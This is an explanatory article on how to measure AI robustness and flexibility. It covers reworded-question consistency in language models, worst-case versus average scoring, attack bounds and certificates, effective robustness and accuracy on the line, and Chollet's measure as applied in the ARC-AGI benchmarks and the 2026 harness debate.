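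On average, the models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower when the test included reworded questions. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. But the rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order (ignoring ties). A buyer who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate could use the original questions, but should expect a lower score in use.

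Part of the drop may have other causes. Lunardi and colleagues checked the rewordings by looking at the pattern of the models' answers and left manual checks for later, so some rewordings may have changed the question. The models may also have seen the original wording during training, which would have made the baseline too high.

Consistency alone was a poor guide to quality. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the correlation was positive, at 0.79. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing, as would happen if each of them picked the same option number every time, like the assistant that says yes to every customer.

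Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked the meaning of their rewordings more carefully and let the models answer in their own words. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to ask for something else. People then reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs of questions and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

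Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points and never by more than 7.3, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% right with the original wording. Its score was the same when the researchers took its most frequent result (correct, incorrect or no attempt) for each question across all wordings. Yet the most frequent result differed from the result on the original wording for 23.1% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out as they had for GPT-4.1 with the meaningless text.

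The quality of the rewordings affected the results. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with GPT-5 as a second judge of meaning. The share of questions with such a mismatch fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for the weaker LLaMA-3 8B. Although they report that the overall pattern held, about a third of GPT-4.1's apparent instability disappeared, which suggests that flawed rewordings can account for much of what looks like fragility in a good model.

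Larger models and those that reasoned at length were generally more consistent, so the strongest systems of late 2026, which neither study includes, may well do better. Prompt formatting can also affect accuracy. Faghih and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 points, though that was the largest change and not a typical one.

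### Average result or worst result

An evaluator can average a system's results across several wordings of each question, or take the worst result for each question, so that a question counts as correct only if the system gets every wording right. In this invented example, two systems answer five questions, each in four wordings.

| Question | Wordings system A gets right | Wordings system B gets right |
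|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average accuracy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Questions right in every wording | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

System A has the higher average, and system B has the higher worst result. If customers ask each question once, in whatever words come to mind, the average is the better guide to how many of them get a right answer. The worst result matters more when a single mistake is expensive, or when someone can keep rephrasing a request until the system makes a mistake, as a customer who wants an undeserved refund might. System B has another advantage that neither percentage shows. Its mistakes are all on question 5, so the shop could send that question to a member of staff.

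Faghih and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA include such a reversal. Averaged across wordings, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 73.7% and Qwen-3 8B's, with its reasoning mode on, was 72.3%. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every wording, GPT-4.1 scored 58.5% and Qwen-3 8B scored 61.5%. GPT-4.1's scores are based on 405 questions and Qwen-3 8B's on 262, so the difference in questions may partly explain the reversal.

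The worst result also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each wording right, it will get all of five wordings right 77% of the time, but all of 20 only 36% of the time. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of rewordings. Flawed rewordings also affect worst-case scores more than averages, because one is enough to fail a question. People agreed with 98% of the rewordings they checked for TruthfulQA. If the other 2% were flawed and flaws occurred independently, about 15% of questions with eight rewordings would contain at least one flawed rewording.

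MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to report both average and worst-case performance, even where nobody is likely to tamper with the inputs, since the worst cases may reveal weaknesses that random changes miss.

### Attacks, certificates and the range between them

An evaluator can try all eight rewordings of a question but not every slightly altered version of a photograph, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels combine in too many ways. For image classifiers, evaluators therefore usually have to settle for two bounds on the worst-case result.

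The goal is to measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change within a stated limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. An attack is a search for a permitted change that produces a wrong label. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but a failed attack is inconclusive because a better search might still succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the label.

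Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 images. The classifier mislabels some from the start and attacks succeed against others, leaving 600 that survive every attack tried. For 350 of those 600, a certificate proves that the correct label cannot change within the limit. Robust accuracy on these images is then at least 35% and at most 60%:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried.

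The other 250 images are undecided. Stronger attacks can only lower the upper bound of 60%, and better proofs can only raise the lower bound of 35%. If the images are a random sample from a larger population, each bound also has a sampling error of about three points either way.

A classifier that uses only two pixels can show how a certificate works. It doubles the first pixel's brightness, subtracts the second's, and outputs "lorry" if the result is above zero. For pixels of 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.7. If neither pixel may change by more than 0.1, the result can fall by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which leaves 0.4. The output is therefore "lorry" for every permitted change, including those that nobody tested. In a large network an exact calculation is usually too slow, so many methods use cautious estimates that overstate how far the result could move. These methods can therefore fail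 to certify an image that is robust. Some other methods give guarantees that hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

A certificate covers one image and one limit on pixel changes. Slightly tilting a photograph of a lorry can change many pixels by more than the limit, even though a person would still see the same lorry. The certificate also doesn't show that the limit was sensible, as Tramèr and colleagues' work on the digit classifier demonstrated.

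The upper bound has a different weakness because it depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for failures. Isaku and colleagues compared a guided search with random changes on three versions of the screw-finding software. Random changes caused failures at rates between 1.5% and 9.9%. The guided search made smaller changes to the image and caused failures at rates between 10.4% and 26.3%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes the curve from such optimised changes as a lower bound on robustness, but that holds only if the search finds the worst possible change. Otherwise, the measured accuracy is higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

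Researchers who proposed a defence for image classifiers often chose the attacks for testing it, and weak attacks made the defence look strong. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked that new defences often failed quickly against new attacks. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without adjustment for each model. They applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The classifiers had not changed, so the earlier figures were loose upper bounds on their robust accuracy. Developers of defences for language models also risk testing them with attacks that are too weak.

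Croce, Hein and other researchers then set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack under the same limits. This made it much harder to climb the ranking by choosing a weak test. Surviving AutoAttack doesn't prove that a model is robust, so the leaderboard also lowers a listed model's score when someone finds a stronger attack on it.

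## Separating robustness from ordinary performance

A system that is better at a task usually scores higher under changed conditions too. That score therefore mixes robustness with ordinary performance, and ranking systems by it alone can put the less robust one first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One classifier labels 80% of standard pictures correctly and 75% of a changed set, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores one point higher on the changed set but drops 14 points from its standard score, compared with five for the first.

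Evaluators have three common ways of correcting for the baseline score. They can disagree about which of two systems is more robust.

### The drop, the retained share and effective robustness

Let b be the baseline score, p the perturbed score and β(b) the perturbed score that one would expect from a system with baseline b. The corrections are then

drop = b − p

retained share = p / b

effective robustness = p − β(b).

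Some evaluators cap the retained share at 1. Effective robustness takes far more work than the other two corrections because the evaluator has to fit a curve to the results of many systems to get the expected score β(b). This invented example applies all three corrections to the same pair of systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 90% | 60% |
| Perturbed score | 72% | 45% |
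| Drop | 18 points | 15 points |
| Retained share | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Expected perturbed score | 75% | 40% |
| Effective robustness | −3 points | +5 points |

B drops by fewer points, but A keeps a larger share of its baseline. The curve predicts that a system like A will lose 15 points and one like B will lose 20, so A did slightly worse than expected and B did better.

The drop helps people plan for extra failures. If A handles 1,000 requests a day and the conditions change, about 180 more will fail each day. The retained share is more useful for comparing results across tasks of different difficulty, because a ten-point loss is a ninth of a 90% baseline but half of a 20% baseline. Effective robustness is mainly for researchers who want to know whether a technique does more than make a system generally better or worse.

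A buyer who expects the changed conditions all the time doesn't need these corrections. Under those conditions, A gets 72% right and B gets 45%, so the buyer should choose A regardless of B's corrected scores.

A robustness score depends as much on what a system is compared with as on how the score is calculated. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that predicts the paths of moving objects, therefore reports two robustness scores. "Quality" compares a predictor under changed conditions with a naive baseline, while "stability" compares it with a counterpart trained without the change. A poor predictor could score well on stability if its counterpart was equally poor.

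### Guessing, small baselines and the cap

If the test that A and B took had four options per question, a system that guessed every time would score about 25% in both conditions. Its drop would be about zero and its retained share about 1. An evaluator can reduce this problem by subtracting the chance score c from both results, which makes the retained share (p − c) / (b − c). A's share then falls from 0.80 to 0.72 and B's from 0.75 to 0.57. B's share falls more because 25 of its original 60 points were available by guessing.

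A low baseline limits how large the drop can be and makes the retained share erratic. A system with a baseline of 8% can't lose more than eight points, so it would meet a tolerance of ten points even if it failed every task after the perturbation. If a system completes four tasks out of 100 at baseline, one more or one fewer success after the perturbation changes its retained share by 0.25.

Which system appears more robust also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. A's error rate rises from 10% to 28%, a factor of 2.8, while B's rises from 40% to 55%, a factor of about 1.4. B is therefore more robust by this measure, although A has the larger retained share. Both measures are valid, but an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

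In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the capped version for agents. They divide accuracy under tool faults, format changes or reworded instructions by baseline accuracy, and record any result above 1 as 1. The cap keeps the metric between 0 and 1, so an agent gets no extra credit when a rewording happens to make a task clearer. It also introduces a small downward bias. If an agent's true accuracy is the same in both conditions, chance might produce a ratio of 1.06 in one test and 0.94 in another. The average is 1.00 without the cap and 0.97 with it.

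Capped scores can also bunch at the top. Rabanser and colleagues report ceiling effects for most models under tool faults and format changes, but sensitivity to rewording varied substantially. A score near 1 may mean that an agent copes well or that the faults were too easy. The researchers note that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. They also describe dividing by the baseline as one of several ways to separate agent reliability from capability.

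### The 2020 study of 204 image classifiers

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to find out whether techniques meant to make image classifiers robust had worked. Researchers usually claimed success when a classifier's score on a robustness test went up. But many of those classifiers also scored higher on ordinary pictures, which could explain the improvement.

The researchers collected 204 classifiers for ImageNet's categories and ran them in 213 test conditions. These classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that used a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Some conditions were synthetic, which means that a program had altered existing pictures. The alterations included 38 kinds of corruption, among them all those in ImageNet-C, as well as artistic restyling and deliberate attacks. Other conditions were natural shifts, which use unmodified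 pictures from a different source. For example, ImageNetV2 is a fresh test set whose makers followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on both sets, so a perfectly robust classifier should also do about equally well on both.

To get the expected score, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the standard models only. They first converted each accuracy to log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. A line through raw percentages could predict scores above 100%, and a line through log-odds can't. In the invented example, A's baseline of 90% has log-odds of ln(90/10) = 2.20 and B's 60% has ln(60/40) = 0.41. The expected scores in the table fit the line

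expected log-odds = 0.84 × baseline log-odds − 0.75,

which gives 1.10 for A and −0.41 for B. Converted back to percentages, these are 75% and 40%.

The real fit was very close. The r² value (the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for) rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and was 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 on the noisiest of the four comparable sets. Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, but the size of the drop could be predicted almost perfectly from its accuracy on the original test.

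Most robustness techniques left the classifiers near the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One classifier trained on 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the loss of about 8.6 expected from the line. Another trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below the line. Taori and colleagues also trained classifiers on as little as a thirty-second of the usual data. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change, so having more pictures of the same kind was probably not what helped.

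Robustness to synthetic changes carried over poorly to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted pictures and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average of all corruptions did. But classifiers trained on pictures with altered brightness had no substantial advantage on the newly collected test sets.

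There were exceptions, such as a classifier trained with synthetic alterations (a combination of the DeepAugment and AugMix methods), which scored 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The study shows that a good average over many synthetic corruptions is weak evidence about untested natural changes, at least for classifiers of that period. Given the exceptions, it doesn't show that synthetic tests are useless.

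The study also found that effective robustness can mislead. A technique can put a classifier further above the line by lowering its baseline score, because the line then predicts a lower perturbed score. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is the perturbed score with the technique minus the perturbed score of the same model without it. In one test, they scored each classifier on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Classifiers trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but those built on ResNet-50 averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, meaning that they labelled the frames less accurately on average than the same models without that training.

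Low scores can also distort the fit. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 all scored near the chance level of 0.5%, while among the most accurate classifiers each extra point on ordinary pictures came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. An evaluator using a single line would have misjudged models at both ends, so Taori and colleagues fitted two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

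### Accuracy on the line

The close fit on ImageNet might have been peculiar to that dataset. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for it on other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. They included old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones in the training data. They also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data.

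The pattern held widely. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the line accounted for 99% of the variation in scores on images with synthetic fog. For satellite images from later years and different regions, it accounted for 98%. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, at 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for models trained from scratch. The line also doesn't help to choose between models with almost equal ordinary scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers.

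Miller and colleagues also offered a partial explanation. Imagine that each picture is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and that two categories form two round clouds of points. A change in conditions brings the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ and pushes the centres in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary and trained without knowledge of the change,

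Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(b),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a position on the bell curve, much as log-odds do. With α/γ = 0.7, a baseline of 90% predicts a score of about 82%, and a baseline of 60% predicts about 57%. The random push hardly matters, because in so many dimensions it is unlikely to line up with any particular classifier's boundary.

Under the same model, the line should fail if an attacker who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the push, if extra training data contains information about that direction, or if the change alters the shape of the clouds and not only their size. Miller and colleagues tested the last case on CIFAR-10. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation with ordinary random noise, but 93% when the noise had the same statistical shape as the pictures.

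Their most worrying exception was Camelyon17, in which a classifier has to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was absent from its training data. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new one. Wide differences remained after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. A hospital could not use β(b) here, because there is no single expected score to compare a classifier with.

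### Changes that reverse the relation

Accuracy on the line is encouraging if the tests contain the changes that do the most damage. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular tests don't contain them. They are concerned with spurious correlations, cues that go with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere.

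Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Relying on the tube improves the model's score on similar images, but could make it miss the disease in patients who have not yet been treated. A model that is better at using the tube therefore has a higher baseline score but may score lower on untreated patients, which is the reverse of the usual relation between the two scores.

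Salaudeen and colleagues derived mathematical conditions under which a test reveals reliance on such cues, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified, because a model that uses every cue in its training data can still do well on them. On such a benchmark, a model that relies on chest tubes and one that ignores them could both have zero effective robustness.

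The argument is convincing about spurious correlations, but the benchmarks can still be useful for other purposes. A haulage firm can use a fog test to estimate accuracy in fog even if the test's results fall perfectly on a line. A benchmark without a line isn't necessarily a good test of spurious cues, since Miller and colleagues broke the line with plain random noise. Preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line is therefore a useful first filter, but an evaluator still has to identify the cue and check that the test changes it.

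Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also turn the relation between baseline and changed scores negative. They proved that, under certain conditions, a simple linear classifier must have a large error on changed data.

A positive line for a whole test set can also hide a negative line for part of it. Suppose, in an invented example, that a changed test set has 100 pictures of cows and camels, 70 with the animals on their usual backgrounds and 30 with the cows on sand and the camels on grass. The first classifier has a baseline of 80% and gets 35 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 right, or 53 in total. The second has a baseline of 90% and gets 56 and 12 right, or 68 in total. The classifier with the higher baseline does better overall but worse on the swapped backgrounds.

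Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of pictures like those 30. They found groups, some containing more than half of the changed test set, in which a higher baseline predicted a lower score. A search for such groups could find some by chance, but the pictures within each group had recognisable content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This is a reason for evaluators to calculate the corrections for important groups of cases as well as for the whole set.

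Fitting a curve is also harder for language models and agents. There may be few comparable systems, and developers seldom disclose enough about training to show which systems count as standard. If the expected score for system B were uncertain by six points either way, its effective robustness of +5 would be indistinguishable from zero. With only two or three systems to compare, an evaluator should report both scores and the drop, but not effective robustness.

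### Whether capability makes robustness redundant

One objection to measuring robustness separately is that if better systems usually do better under changed conditions, perhaps developers should just build better systems. Rabanser and colleagues consider this objection for agent reliability as a whole, and accept that it holds at perfect accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, just as a classifier that never errs can't have a higher error rate for one group of people than for another.

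Robustness requires perfect accuracy under every condition in the range, not just at baseline. Failures can go unnoticed even when the test includes foggy pictures. If one picture in 100 is foggy, a classifier can get every foggy picture wrong and still be 99% accurate overall.

Two systems with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks with one that fails on different tasks in each run. A company can pass the difficult tasks to a person in advance only with the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues also expect accuracy to stay below 100% for the foreseeable future, since people keep designing harder benchmarks as systems improve.

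The objection contains some good advice. On ImageNetV2, where systems fell close to the line, raising ordinary accuracy was a more dependable way to raise the changed score than most of the robustness techniques that Taori and colleagues tested. But someone has to measure both scores on many systems to learn whether the systems fall close to a line, and the tumour classifiers show how badly a hospital could go wrong by assuming that they do.

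## Measuring flexibility by how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

A flexibility test needs tasks that developers could not prepare for, because practice can produce the same score as adaptation, as with the two office agents. Chollet argues that developers can use unlimited training data or built-in knowledge to give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it generalizes.

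Chollet uses chess to show why the same score means different things for people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other difficult things. We can't infer the same from a chess program's strength, because its programmers may have done most of the thinking. Chollet therefore proposes measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much a system learns to do relative to what it already knew and how much practice it needed.

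### The four components

The first component is the scope, which is the range of tasks that count. Generalization difficulty is how far a task requires a system to go beyond what it has already seen. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. If G_i, P_i and E_i are the generalization difficulty, priors and experience for task i, a simplified version of the measure is

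skill-acquisition efficiency = average of G_i / (P_i + E_i) over all tasks i in the scope.

Suppose two systems master the same unfamiliar game, which has a generalization difficulty of 12 in some invented unit. The first starts with priors of 2 and needs experience of 4, so its efficiency is 12/(2 + 4), or 2. The second needs the same experience but starts with priors of 20, because its developers trained it on similar games, so its efficiency is 12/(20 + 4), or 0.5. An evaluator who counted only the moves each system made would rate them as equally efficient.

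In practice, experience during the test is the only component that is easy to measure, because evaluators can count examples or moves. The evaluator chooses the scope. Priors are very hard to estimate for a model trained on much of the web, since outsiders rarely know what its training included. Chollet defines generalization difficulty using the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, and no general method can compute those lengths. Test designers therefore measure experience and try to make every task new and solvable using only knowledge that everyone has.

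### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet applied this approach in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which he released in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, made up of coloured cells and no larger than 30 by 30. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, for example. The tasks draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist, rather than on language or facts about the world. The small number of pairs limits the solver's experience of each task, and a private set of tasks prevents developers from preparing the answers.

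The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests. By 2024, the best entry had reached 53.5%. The foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, takes people about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. More than 400 untrained people tried its tasks so that the designers could keep only the ones people could solve. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

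Some of that progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of them, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The private tasks are then still new, but they closely resemble the practice puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that this has probably happened, intentionally or not. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which matches the benchmark's colour code. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours.

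Specialised preparation can also give a much smaller model a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and enlarged the training data with altered examples. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of the first score came from priors and experience, in Chollet's sense, that the designers supplied, and the percentage does not account for either.

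### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. A model's prompt states only that it is playing a game and should try to win. Each game starts with an easy level that teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

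The designers tested novelty partly by writing programs to play the games. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This is a rough, practical test related to Chollet's idea of measuring difficulty by program length. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the opening levels.

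Developers can see only 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 semi-private games over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics.

To set the human reference, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, typically about ten for each game. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two people completed all its levels on their first try. ARC Prize therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person may not be able to. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but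 only two of 14 finished another.

### How the scoring works

The scoring rule is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level that an agent completes, let a be the number of actions it took and h the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first try, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people completed it. The level score is

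S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An uncompleted level scores zero. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that used the official scorer, gives the version above.

Suppose that five people complete a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions, so the baseline is 20. An agent that takes 30 actions scores (20/30)², or 44%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. An agent that takes 16 would score 156%, but scores are capped at 115%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline, here 100 actions, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. ARC Prize reports that this has a negligible effect on scores. That is true for the level itself, but the model also loses the chance to do well on later levels.

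Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score is the smaller of two quantities:

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that completes all five levels, scoring 44% on the first and 115% on each of the others, gets 100% because its total for the game is capped there. A perfect score on a game therefore doesn't require human-level efficiency on every level. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

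ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and capped level scores at 100%, until a change that its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates to 14 April. The baseline no longer depends on one unusually lucky or skilled player, but it still excludes everyone who failed the level. A forum critic, momom2, objected to this exclusion and compared the claim that humans score 100% and AI under 1% to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. OpenAI later estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is a demanding reference rather than the performance of an average person.

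*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that RHAE counts only actions in the game, however long a model reasons between them. This is appropriate for measuring how much experience a system needs, but a system could get a high score by computing for hours before each move.

### Results from March to December 2026

According to the April version of the technical report, the best score on the semi-private games at release was 0.50%. The next models tested also scored below 1%. ARC Prize examined 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models kept mistaking unfamiliar games for ones such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and its prior knowledge got in the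 way of learning the new rules.

Scores then rose quickly. The two harnesses in this table differ in how much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep.

| When reported, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
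| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are less certain because they come from a short news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, about results the foundation released on 4 December. Faisal also reports that four competition teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with a best score of 91.25%.

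Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once the systems could solve the games. At its maximum reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Differences between such models may therefore reflect which games they understand more than how efficiently they play.

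The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### One model with two scores

On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The adapter adds no hints about the games.

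OpenAI had argued for these settings about five weeks before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that evaluators should use the settings customers get in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

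According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its own developer designed. It believes that a future system with human-like general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, and it notes that the games are closed and predictable, unlike most of the real world.

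Critics attribute more of the result to the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also objects to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter.

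TNW's objection to the comparison is correct, but its headline claims too much. The best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months without the adapter. Sol also had its reasoning preserved in OpenAI's test, but it scored only 38.3%, on easier games than the ones Astra played. The model therefore has a large effect on the score, but so does the harness, since switching it raised Astra's score by 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting and by 45 at the "high" setting. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different settings, because each is the best of six runs on its harness.

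The two effects can't simply be added. Across the six settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapter. Reasoning effort made a large difference when the model lost its earlier reasoning after each move and almost none when it kept it, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show. The proxy therefore measures the flexibility of a model and harness together, so a score is incomplete without the name of the harness.

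According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers harnesses unfair if they were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction fits his formula, because a harness with strategies for grid games adds to the priors, while general-purpose memory adds no knowledge of the games. Human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer.

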